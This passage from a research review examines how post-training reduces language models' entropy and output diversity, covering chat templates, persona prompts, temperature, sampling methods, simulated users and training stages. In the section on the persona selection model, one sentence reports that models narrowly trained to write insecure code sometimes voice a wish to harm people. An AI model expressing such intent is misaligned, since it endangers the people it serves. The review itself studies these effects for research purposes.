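We would expect any language model, even one without assistant training, to have higher entropy on a web page than on an explanation of how vaccines work. The explanation follows a fairly predictable course, while a web page may be a product listing, a news story or a personal diary, and a model reading it without a prompt has to infer which.

This objection doesn't hold for role and authorship, because the grid compares formats on identical text and authors on identical questions. But G. and Lindsey don't report the base model's entropy on the same C4 passages. If the base model's median were 1.8 nats, the post-trained model's 1.74 would be only about 3 percent lower, and entropy on web text would be almost unaffected. If it were 2.5 nats, post-training would have reduced it by about 30 percent.

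G. and Lindsey probably computed the figure, or could have. For an appendix on internal representations, they ran both the base and the post-trained Llama on C4 text. They grouped each model's activations by eight quantities, including the entropy of its next prediction, and compared the two models at equal values of each. For seven of the eight, the activations pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.33 to 0.74. When the post-trained model generated its own chat answers, its similarity to the base model was slightly to moderately negative for all eight.

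Authorship seems to matter more than format here. In a related check, G. and Lindsey kept the post-trained model and the chat format fixed, but replaced the assistant's messages with another Qwen model's. The activations for the two sets of messages still pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

This supports the idea that the post-trained model processes web text much as the base model does. G. and Lindsey's experiment on surprising tokens also supports it, since the two models responded similarly on web text. But matching the models at equal entropy removes any difference in entropy between them, which is the difference at issue. The similarity scores could stay the same even if post-training had made the model highly certain at twice as many tokens on a web page.

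*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but it does not report the models' entropy on human text. It studies entropy calibration, which is whether the entropy of the text a model generates matches the model's average surprise on human text. The Llama 3 results are also in doubt, because instruction tuning seemed to worsen calibration only in that family, and the paper raises the possibility that the tokenizer was misconfigured.

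The nearest substitute is still Li and colleagues' token count, which showed no loss on human-written text. The count is a poor guide to entropy, and it can't isolate web pages because it pools eleven datasets, only one of which is C4.

Even if the missing figure showed no loss, the two models might still predict human text differently. Li and colleagues also tested Llama 2 on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a story passage. They counted how many guesses a model needed to reach the correct word, starting with the word it rated most likely and working down. The 70-billion-parameter base model needed 6.2 on average and the RLHF version 8.6. Sharpening or flattening a model's probabilities doesn't change the order of its guesses, so post-training must have done something else as well. A post-trained model could therefore be as uncertain about a story as its base model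 but rank the correct words lower.

### Reading a page and writing one

G. and Lindsey's evidence from outside the assistant's turn comes from text they fed to the models. The post-trained models did not write any user messages or web pages themselves. High entropy on a user's message therefore means the model was unsure what the user would say next, but it doesn't show that the model would write varied messages in the user's role.

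A model writing a web page is soon continuing its own text, which is one of the conditions under which G. and Lindsey find lower entropy. Li and colleagues have some evidence about this case. They had models continue the openings of passages from the eleven datasets, which included encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and web pages as well as chats. The RLHF models predicted their own continuations better than the base models predicted theirs. So a post-trained model might keep most of its uncertainty while reading someone else's page but lose much of it when writing one.

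That would be consistent with what G. and Lindsey say about a model's own text, but it would make their result less reassuring in practice. Someone who drops the chat template hoping for more varied fiction would avoid the effect of the assistant's turn, but not the effect of the text being the model's own.

### Narrow questions and older models

Nearly all 20 questions in the grid are requests for explanation, such as "What causes earthquakes?" and "How do airplanes stay in the sky?" A couple are more reflective, such as the one about the meaning of life. The grid has no requests for stories, poems or computer programs. Good explanations of earthquakes have a lot in common, so a model can lose entropy on them without losing much that a reader would miss.

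The post-trained Llama and its base model read the same answers, so the choice of questions can't by itself explain why they differ, though it could affect the size of the difference. G. and Lindsey used the same questions for the grid, the five-model comparison and the size comparison, so we can't judge from the agreement among those results how well they carry over to other tasks.

The five models in the grid date from 2023 and 2024, and G. and Lindsey acknowledge that these models are well behind the frontier. The trend with model size gives some reason to expect at least as large an authorship effect in stronger models. But developers also train newer models differently, and a trend across older models can't account for that.

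G. and Lindsey also didn't test agentic work, and they say they don't know how the effect behaves when a model's own writing alternates so closely with files, retrieved documents and the output of software tools. If entropy responds quickly to who wrote the text, it should rise while the model reads a file and fall when the model resumes writing. If it depends on how much of the preceding text the model wrote, a long file might leave the model less certain for some time afterwards.

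## Whether diversity returns when the prompt changes

If post-training has only made a model predictable in one context, a prompt that takes the model out of that context should bring back much of its variety. No prompt can do this if post-training has removed the variety itself. Researchers can test which has happened without further training by running the same weights on the same task with two different prompts and comparing how varied the answers are.

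A full recovery would be strong evidence against a general loss. A partial recovery is harder to interpret, because the model is soon continuing its own text, where G. and Lindsey expect low entropy in any format. To measure how far diversity recovers, let $D_{post}$ be the post-trained model's diversity under an ordinary prompt, $D_{new}$ its diversity after some change, and $D_{base}$ the base model's diversity. The share of the gap that the change closes is

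$$\frac{D_{new}-D_{post}}{D_{base}-D_{post}}$$

Without the base model's diversity score, we can't tell whether a prompt change that doubles the aligned model's diversity closes nearly all of the gap between the two models or only a small part of it.

### The same weights with and without a chat template

Yun and colleagues gave nine tasks to five post-trained models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Each model received every task both in its full chat template and as a plain-text instruction, always at temperature 1.0. For six tasks, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the mean embedding distance. For the other three, they sampled 1,024 answers, had GPT-4o label each one with its topic, destination or book title, and computed the entropy of the labels.

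Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The last four rows here are the exceptions.

| Model | Task | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Completing a story (ROCStory) | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Answering questions (NQ) | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Explaining (ELI5) | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Recommending travel | 1.02 | 3.37 |
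| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Using given words (CommonGen) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Recommending travel | 3.87 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Writing news | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Recommending books | 4.30 | 4.09 |

The exceptions are small, at 4 to 10 percent, while some of the gains are very large. If the travel entropies use natural logarithms, Qwen's recommendations went from the equivalent of about 3 equally common destinations to 29. (Yun and colleagues define this entropy as a fraction of its maximum, which can't exceed 1, so the travel and book figures are probably unnormalised.)

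On some tasks, the choice of model matters as much as the template. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which went through SFT but no preference training, scored 0.39 on ROCStory with its template, about the same as Llama without one.

### Which part of the template matters

To find out which part of the template reduced variety, Yun and colleagues tested two intermediate formats on three of the models. One kept the template's layout but replaced its special tokens with meaningless substitutes. The other dropped the special tokens and marked the turns with the plain words "user" and "assistant". The plain-word format gave more variety than the full template or the version with meaningless substitutes, but substantially less than the bare instruction.

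Replacing the special tokens with nonsense increased variety only modestly, though it should have restored most of it if the tokens themselves caused the collapse. Ordinary words that mark the turns were enough to keep diversity down. These results fit a collapse in the assistant role better than one caused by particular tokens. But a base model might also write less varied text after the word "assistant", since documents laid out like that are often support transcripts or interviews, and Yun and colleagues didn't run a base model on the four formats.

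Another of their experiments better tests whether the collapse follows the trained format. They fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions in a chat template, and a second copy on the same instructions as plain text. The second copy learned to answer without a template, so if a model collapses wherever it has learned to act as the assistant, this copy should be about as repetitive on plain-text instructions as the first copy is inside its template.

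On ROCStory, the first copy scored 0.36 with its template and 0.47 without it, while the copy trained on plain text scored 0.40. Most of the benefit of plain text disappeared when the model was trained on plain text, and the same happened on another story task. On the question-answering tasks, however, the copy trained on plain text was more varied than the first copy was in either format. Yun and colleagues treat the two plain-text conditions as roughly equal overall. The story results suggest that some of the variety people get by dropping a template comes from using the model in a format it wasn't trained on.

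### What else changes without the template

*As a Language Model* (2026), a paper on how models refer to themselves, argues that comparing a model with and without the chat template is a way to separate its weights from its deployment format. The weights are the same in both conditions, but the task may differ. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models neutral openings such as "Let's think step by step." Inside a chat template, the models often asked what the user wanted to think about. Without one, they continued the text, writing anything from Bible commentary to competitive programming.

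Kwon and Zou also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with fourteen models. Without templates, the answers compared time not only to the familiar rivers and weavers but also to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. The request states the task explicitly, so a change of task is a less likely explanation for the difference. However, they show the difference only in a scatter plot, without a diversity score or a base model for comparison.

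Models also break down more often without a template. In Kwon and Zou's main experiment, between 1.9 percent (DeepSeek) and 10.3 percent (Qwen) of outputs repeated a phrase, usually until they reached the length limit. Yun and colleagues found that news articles also varied more in length without the template. A set of answers with a short article, a long one and a page of repetition can score as diverse even if it contains few ideas.

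Quality also tends to fall when the template is removed. Yun and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama solved 39 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems with its template and 24 percent without it, while the base model solved 26 percent. On a test of following precise instructions, the fine-tuned model scored 31 percent with the template and 16 percent without it, and the base model scored 18 percent. On both tests, the fine-tuned model lost everything it had gained from fine-tuning when the template was dropped. Yun and colleagues report base-model results only here, and the results support the context-dependent view because they suggest that a post-trained model without its template behaves much like its base model. However, these tests measure accuracy rather than diversity, and the pattern doesn't hold for every task. At writing code, the fine-tuned model did better without the template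 than with it, and better than the base model.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, supplied the missing comparison by having five models write stories for 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. They gave the base version of each model plain text and tested the post-trained version both with and without its template. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt, each beginning with the first 20 tokens of a different human-written story to keep all the models on the same task.

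Without the template, the post-trained models recovered some diversity, but every model stayed significantly below its base version on both the Vendi score and another measure of variety in meaning. Peeperkorn and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in charts, so we can safely conclude only that the recovery was real but incomplete. This is evidence against the view that the template explains the whole loss. It is weaker evidence against G. and Lindsey's account, because each story soon consists mainly of the model's own words.

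### Higher temperature

The other remedies leave the model in the assistant's turn, as do persona prompts and suppressing Olmo 3's written reasoning. If these methods restore variety, the assistant role alone can't cause the collapse.

The simplest way to make a model's output more varied is to raise the temperature. At temperature $T$, the program draws each token $v$ with a probability proportional to $p_v^{1/T}$, where $p_v$ is the model's original probability for that token. Raising $T$ makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are good alternatives or nonsense. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the most likely word and 0.001 to a sensible alternative, and divides the remaining 0.009 evenly among ten thousand unsuitable tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, the most likely word falls to 51 percent and the alternative rises to only 0.5 percent, while the unsuitable tokens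 together get 48 percent.

Real models show something similar. Yun and colleagues found that higher temperatures increased diversity in both formats, but by much less inside the full template. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) found that instruction-tuned Qwen models produced comments on Reddit news with significantly less variety of meaning than base models did, measured at a range of temperatures. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) also reports that higher temperatures did not restore diversity, although it tested this in only one family of small models.

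The clearest figures come from Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They trained a model with 2.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned it in the standard way and had it write stories at several temperatures. The diversity score, as judged by GPT-5.4, rose from 5.07 at a temperature of 0.6 to 7.39 at 1.0, then fell to 6.41 at 1.1. Raising the temperature above 1.0 therefore brought this model no closer to the base model's diversity. The score may have fallen because the judge labelled incoherent stories alike.

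Peeperkorn and colleagues tried to be more selective by using the base model as a guide. At each step they kept only the tokens that made up the top 95 percent of the post-trained model's probability, then averaged the two models' log-probabilities over those tokens. The gains were significant but modest, and Llama 3.1 8B showed none on the measures taken within each prompt. When the post-trained model gives one token more than 95 percent of the probability, the method keeps only that token, so the base model has no effect on the choice.

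### Asking for variety

People often try to get more variety by asking for more creative answers. When Yun and colleagues did this inside the template, ROCStory diversity in a small Llama model rose from 0.20 to 0.23, about a sixth of the way to the 0.38 it reached without a template. On other tasks, the same request closed over 90 percent of the gap for news topics and raised diversity above the no-template level for travel, but variety in book recommendations fell by more than half.

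In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed asking the model for several responses and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. They reason that a collapsed model returns something close to its most likely output for any request. If asked for a single joke, it will tend to give the same one each time, but its most likely answer to a request for a distribution of jokes has to contain several. On poems, stories and jokes, this method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests.

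Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap to a base model across the training stages of Tulu 3 70B. The task was continuing poems, and they measured diversity as mean embedding distance, expressed as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, while Verbalized Sampling kept it at about 30. They describe this as retaining 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. Direct requests still retained 23.8 percent after DPO, so Verbalized Sampling closed about 56 percent of the gap between direct requests and the base model.

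A model that writes five poems in one reply can avoid repeating the earlier ones, just as West and Potts' aligned models avoided repeats to make their number sequences look even. This could explain some of the gain in diversity, but not most of it if Zhang and colleagues scored all thirty samples per prompt together. They drew the samples in groups of five, so only 60 of the 435 pairs would have come from the same reply.

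Asking for probabilities, as Verbalized Sampling does, may not be necessary. When people rated pairs of jokes for dissimilarity on a four-point scale, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling scored 3.01. For stories, however, the plain list scored 2.76, barely above direct requests at 2.74, while Verbalized Sampling scored 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) counted how many valid answers Llama 8B and GPT-4o could produce to simple questions, and found that Verbalized Sampling had no consistent advantage over a plain request for many answers.

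Changing the wording of the prompt restored about half of the missing variety, even though the model was still responding in the assistant's turn with no special character to play. Much of the apparent loss in the weights must therefore depend on how the request is worded. This is evidence against a general loss of variety, but it also shows that "the assistant role" is too broad a description of where the collapse happens.

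### Larger models, and a remedy in training

Springer and colleagues tested how much diversity such prompts can restore in public models, comparing base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). In their Stories benchmark, a model writes stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another model then labels each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name. The score is the average entropy of the labels.

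Stories became more varied as base models got larger, but less varied as post-trained models did. Springer and colleagues credit an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, with finding this decline first, and they show that it mostly persists when the prompt asks for variety. They had models brainstorm before writing, or write up to 32 stories in one context with an instruction to make them different. Writing many stories together helped most and stopped the decline in Llama, but neither method made the post-trained models' stories as varied as those of their base versions.

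Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Verbalized Sampling increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. The two findings are compatible, since a larger model may have lost more diversity and so have more to regain. The comparison used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and their smaller versions. Their base models aren't public, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the larger models lost more.

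Springer and colleagues' own remedy, annotation-anchored training, changes how the model is trained. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage describing details such as its topic, location and the people in it. During SFT, they put similar tags between the prompt and the answer but excluded them from the training objective, so the model learned to write an answer from given tags without learning which tags to choose. When someone uses the model, it first samples its own tags and then writes to fit them.

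| Parameters | Base model | Standard SFT | With annotations | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The largest model had almost the same diversity as its annotated base model (8.27), and its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning were close to those of the SFT model. However, the method requires developers to annotate the pretraining data and train from scratch. When Springer and colleagues applied only the second half of the method to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model, diversity rose only from 6.64 to 7.06.

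In the most informative test of the two views, the annotated models answered without writing tags first. At 2.5 billion parameters, diversity fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to the 6.88 of standard SFT. The same weights therefore produced answers as varied as a base model's when they wrote tags first, but with almost as little variety as an ordinary post-trained model's when they didn't.

The model writes those tags itself, where an ordinary model would begin its answer. At 2.5 billion parameters the tags apparently stayed varied after post-training, which suggests that the loss of diversity falls mainly on the kinds of text that post-training teaches the model to produce, rather than on everything it writes in the assistant's turn. The two smaller models lost some diversity relative to their annotated base versions (from 8.51 to 7.87 and from 8.27 to 7.67), so some of the narrowing may spread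 to text outside the training objective. These models had only SFT, and DPO or reinforcement learning, which train on judgments of whole answers, might narrow the choice of tags as well.

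## Whether another persona restores the lost entropy

Persona prompts help separate three things that coincide in an ordinary chat reply: the assistant's turn, the default Assistant persona, and text that the model wrote itself. Telling the model that it is a pirate changes the character who answers, whereas asking for five jokes instead of one changes the request. The model still writes the pirate's reply in the assistant's turn.

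| Case | Assistant's turn | Default persona | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reply in the character of a pirate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another model's answer, placed in the reply | Yes | Yes | No |
| A message the model writes in the user's turn | No | No | Yes |

When the model answers as a pirate, only the default persona is missing, so entropy should recover only if that persona causes the collapse.

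### Pirates and scientists

G. and Lindsey repeated their comparison of five models reading one another's answers, this time with a system prompt telling all five to be a pirate or all five to be a scientist. Under both prompts, every model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Pirate vocabulary can't explain this, because the other four models were writing as pirates too. A model's lower entropy on its own text therefore doesn't depend on the default Assistant persona.

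The second experiment used only one post-trained model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote answers under each of eight personas, then read every answer under all eight. Entropy was lower when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. Llama's base version showed the same pattern much more weakly, so most of the effect comes from post-training.

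When the personas match, the model is reading text it wrote under the same instructions, so its entropy should be close to what it was during writing. These cases show roughly how uncertain the model is when it speaks as a pirate. According to G. and Lindsey, using a persona other than the Assistant for both writing and reading raises entropy only slightly, while mismatched personas raise it more.

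The pirate prompt increased entropy only slightly. If the default persona were the main cause of the collapse, the prompt should have restored most of the entropy that post-training removed. G. and Lindsey don't compare the increase with the total loss, so we can only infer that most of the loss remains. This inference is fairly safe, because the post-trained model keeps its strong preference for matched personas under every persona, and the base model doesn't share that preference.

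Even the small increase may overstate how much variety comes back. A pirate's dialect could be harder to predict than plain explanatory prose for any model, including one without post-training. The right comparison is with the base model playing the same pirate and generating its own answers to the same questions.

The increase might also be too small, because a system prompt doesn't always replace the default persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that models typically accepted a role such as lawyer or debugger while still identifying as an AI. When told it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B replied that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. A scientist prompt might likewise leave much of the Assistant in place. This is less likely for the pirate, which was among the roles least similar to Qwen's default persona.

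The persona experiments count against a narrow version of the context-dependent view, in which the collapse is limited to one character. They don't distinguish the broader version from the global-loss view, because both imply that a model playing a pirate in the assistant's turn will be predictable.

### The Assistant as a reference point

G.'s paper on self-recognition, mentioned earlier for its results on famous passages, also tests how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct responds to text from other personas. The model summarized each of 30 news articles in one sentence as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. G. then showed it the summaries while it played each of these characters, and also as the default Assistant, and asked whether it had written them. The claim rate is the probability that it answered "Me".

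As the default Assistant, the model readily claimed the summaries of personas like the librarian and the professor, but not those of more distinctive ones like the pirate and the dragon. In an initial test with ten personas, its claim rate ranged from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate.

To explain these differences, G. calculated an entropy gap for each persona $p$:

$$\Delta H_p = H_{Asst}(text_p) - H_p(text_p)$$

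The first term is the model's average token entropy when it reads the persona's summaries as the Assistant, and the second is its entropy when it reads the same summaries as the persona that wrote them. For example, if the model's entropy on the pirate's summaries is 2.0 nats as the Assistant and 1.4 nats as the pirate, the gap is 0.6 nats.

G. also measured how far each persona is from the Assistant inside the network, by taking the model's average activations under each persona's system prompt and computing the distance between them. Across the 22 personas, the three quantities were closely related:

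| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Claim rate and distance from the Assistant | −0.88 |
| Claim rate and entropy gap | −0.81 |
| Distance from the Assistant and entropy gap | +0.66 |

The further a persona is from the Assistant, the less often the model in the Assistant role identifies the persona's text as its own, and the more the model's entropy drops when it reads that text in character. The last correlation is the weakest, with distance accounting for a little under half of the variation in the entropy gap.

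These results suggest that a persona prompt changes which text is predictable to the model. The model is less uncertain about pirate talk when prompted to be a pirate than when it is the Assistant. However, the gap between the two measurements doesn't show how high either one is. A gap of 0.6 nats could separate 2.0 from 1.4, or 0.7 from 0.1. Both measurements also come from the model reading the summary in the user's message, so they don't measure its entropy while writing.

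The natural next step was to apply the same formula when the reader isn't the Assistant. For a reader $e$ and a writer $g$, it becomes

$$\Delta H_{lit}(g;e) = H_e(text_g) - H_g(text_g)$$

This predicted claim rates well for readers close to the Assistant, with correlations of −0.81 for the professor and −0.76 for the librarian. It failed for distinctive readers such as the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare. For them, a better predictor was

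$$\Delta H_A(g;e) = H_{Asst}(text_g) - H_e(text_g)$$

which replaces the writer's entropy with the Assistant's. As the pirate, the model tends to claim a text if it reads that text with more certainty as the pirate than as the Assistant. Who actually wrote the text matters less. This may explain some lopsided results: as the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

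G. checked whether any other persona could replace the Assistant in the last formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the Assistant was among the three best of 23 candidates, and no other persona did as well overall. For readers resembling the Assistant, the Assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd. G. proposes that the model implicitly compares the hypothesis that its current persona wrote a text with the hypothesis that the Assistant wrote it. The Assistant would be the default alternative because the model represents every other persona as a departure from it.

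This is a speculative explanation for correlations in a single model. When G. used the pattern to predict claim rates for personas left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.47. The study also concerns claims of authorship rather than variety, and a model could recognise its own pirate prose perfectly even if all its pirate stories were nearly the same. The study does add some evidence to the entropy results that the Assistant still influences the model's judgements when another character is nominally speaking.

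A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to measuring predictability. The model played a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, each answering a question about looking at the stars, and G. measured the surprise of the tokens in each reply. Average surprise quickly became low under the prompt that had produced the reply. It was two to three times as high over the first 20 tokens under a generic assistant prompt, but the difference shrank later in the reply.

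The curves start oddly, though, with a surprise of 15 to 22 nats on the first token even under the original prompt. Even 15 nats means a probability of about three in ten million, and a model would almost never draw such a token from its own distribution, so the conditions for writing and reading probably differed. The values for later tokens are more believable, and they fit the finding that a character's replies are predictable to the model playing that character.

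### Simulation, selection and enaction

In a strict version of Janus's simulator picture, post-training only selects the Assistant from the characters the model can play and leaves the others unchanged. A pirate prompt should then bring back roughly the base model's pirate, with most of its variety. The small increase in entropy counts against this strict version.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the simulator picture into a broader account of AI assistants. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One piece of evidence is that narrow training can change the whole character. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes start to express a wish to harm people. The proposed explanation is that inserting vulnerabilities into someone's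 code is evidence that the person doing it is malicious.

This account is about character, so applying it to entropy means extending it. Training that gives a model a more definite representation of the Assistant should make the Assistant's responses more predictable, which would explain why entropy is lowest under the default persona. The pirate persona's predictability needs a further explanation. The pirate may be the Assistant playing a pirate, since Marks and colleagues allow for one persona acting as another. Or the Assistant's traits may become stronger in everything the model writes, which they call persona leakage.

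On the enaction reading, post-training changes how the model relates to its own words. G. and Lindsey suggest thinking of entropy as a penalty for simulating someone other than itself. The penalty should be lowest for the Assistant, higher for a pirate and higher again for text the model didn't write, which is roughly what they found. They attribute the low entropy both to how likely the text is under the model's current prompt and to how much training the model has had on that kind of text. When the prompt calls for a pirate, pirate text is likely, but the model has had less training on it than on the Assistant's text.

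The enaction reading therefore explains the order of the results more directly. The persona selection model can also explain that order with the help of leakage, but neither account predicts the size of the differences. Measuring the base model's entropy under each persona would show how much post-training lowered it for each one. If the drop were about as large for the pirate as for the Assistant, it would be hard to maintain that post-training had mainly refined one character.

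To see where the Assistant sits among other characters, Lu and colleagues had three post-trained models answer questions in 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The leading direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant almost at the professional end. The Assistant Axis is their name for a closely related direction, which runs from the average role to the default Assistant. When they pushed base models along this axis, the models increasingly described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, so the axis isn't entirely a product of post-training.

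This supports the idea that post-training builds on a character the base model could already play. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties the model only loosely to that character. Conversations about coding kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it, even without a persona prompt.

Moving a model along the axis away from the Assistant does not necessarily make its writing more varied, however, because the model can take on another stock character. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant, both began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

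### Models that play the user

Playing a user is harder for an assistant model than playing a pirate, because the user and the assistant are opposite roles. Researchers often need simulated users to test chatbots, and most have created them by giving an assistant model a persona prompt that tells it to act as a user. The model then writes the simulated user's messages in the assistant's turn.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared such prompted assistants with UserLM-8b, a base Llama model they trained to write the human side of about 344,000 real conversations. They scored the variety of 2,000 opening messages from each source, giving higher scores when pairs of messages shared fewer words.

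| Source of the opening messages | Word variety |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a user | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user | 74.4 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct, prompted to act as a user | 81.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 94.6 |
| Real users | 94.0 |

The prompts told the assistants to be brief and to make occasional typing errors, which gave them some help in matching real users. The most useful comparison is between Llama3-8b-Instruct and UserLM-8b, because both come from the same base model. Llama3-8b-Instruct was trained further as an assistant and UserLM-8b as a user, and only UserLM-8b matched the variety of real people. This suggests that whether further training narrows a model depends on what it teaches. The score counts only words, though, so short messages and misspellings can raise it without adding ideas.

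These opening messages came from conversations with different aims, so the score mostly reflects variety across requests. Naous and colleagues also ran ten conversations for each of 65 mathematics and programming tasks. These show how much a simulated user varies when its aim stays the same. On a scale where higher scores mean less shared wording, GPT-4o scored 0.40 and UserLM-8b scored 0.71. Part of the difference probably arose because UserLM-8b added requirements that weren't in the task, which GPT-4o rarely did.

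The assistants prompted to play the user also had trouble staying in character. When they asked a question and the other side replied that it didn't know, they often answered it themselves. They went back to acting as the assistant in roughly 20 to 60 percent of conversations. The prompt changed their character only partly, which may help explain the limited variety.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had eleven post-trained models write the user's messages as well as the assistant's. After each model answered a question, they used the chat template to open a new user turn and had the same model write the next message. G. and Lindsey didn't test this. In their experiments, post-trained models read text placed in the user's turn but didn't write the user's messages.

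At a temperature of 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, the models rarely produced a real reaction to the answer. Many repeated the original question or continued as the assistant. Raising the temperature to 1 increased Qwen3.5-27B's share of genuine follow-ups from 0 to 22 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 1.5 to 35.9 percent on expert science questions. The share for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, stayed at 0.1 percent on the mathematics questions.

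A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the Qwen result doesn't come from flattening them. The model already assigned some probability to plausible user reactions, but its most likely continuation was something else. This is limited evidence that variety remains outside the assistant's turn, because Shekkizhar and colleagues measured whether a message responded to the conversation, and a model could write the same sensible follow-up every time. They also tested no base models, which might repeat the question just as often.

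An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training can narrow predictions in the user's turn too. The user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task, and the model has to continue the user's message with the result. Heads means a probability problem, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The model gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Across many variants, including ones with the sides reversed, it favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50 percent.

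Over those two outcomes, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while the model's prediction has about 0.06. Post-training had removed most of the uncertainty about a word in the user's message. The example is extreme because it uses a task that the model strongly avoids, so it is weak evidence about ordinary user messages. Marks and colleagues also report that, in their experience, post-trained models write much like base models outside a dialogue. When a request for a poem about cats had no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a data file for a programming notebook.

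### Variety within and across personas

A collection of answers from eight characters can be varied even if each character always gives the same answer. Suppose we choose a persona $P$ at random and the model then writes an answer $Y$. The total entropy over whole answers is

$$H(Y) = H(Y|P) + I(Y;P)$$

The first term is the average entropy within a persona. The second, the mutual information, is the entropy added by the choice of persona. If each of eight personas has two equally likely answers and no two personas share one, the first term is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the second is log 8, or 2.08 nats. They sum to 2.77 nats, the entropy of sixteen equally likely answers, even though each persona gives only two.

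The persona experiments suggest that a single non-Assistant persona is slightly more varied than the Assistant, and that most of the added variety comes from switching between personas. G. and Lindsey found only slightly higher token entropy when the model left the Assistant persona, although token entropy measures only indirectly how many different answers the model would give. G.'s results suggest that switching can add a lot of variety, at least in style, since the model could easily tell the pirate's summaries from the Assistant's. Switching would add less if all the personas resembled the librarian and the professor, whose summaries the model readily attributed to the Assistant.

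Some developers already use personas to add variety. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes drawing a persona for each simulated conversation to expose an assistant to a wider range of user behaviour during training. The variety comes from a supplied list of personas and the random draw, so the model doesn't have to be any less predictable when playing any one of them.

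By the same formula, choosing among eight personas can add at most 2.08 nats to a whole answer, however long it is. If post-training has removed half a nat per token, a 200-token answer has lost 100 nats. A persona list therefore can't replace the token-by-token variation that was lost. Most of that variation may be in wording that few readers would miss, though, and eight different approaches to a story could be worth more to them.

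## Which training stages cause the loss, and how far it spreads

Researchers have reached different conclusions about which stage of post-training reduces a model's variety the most. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from 2024, measured diversity after each step of the usual pipeline, in models fine-tuned under controlled conditions. According to Karouzos and colleagues, that study attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward-based step, while other studies attributed the loss in stories to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT. They add that none of these studies separated the effect of the training method from the effect of the data.

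### Three lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model. Apart from the base model, they belong to three lines:

- Think writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers. Its SFT data was about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
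- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data was about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Think and Instruct both go through DPO and RLVR after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues gave every model 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They removed any written reasoning and scored only the final answers, sixteen per prompt.

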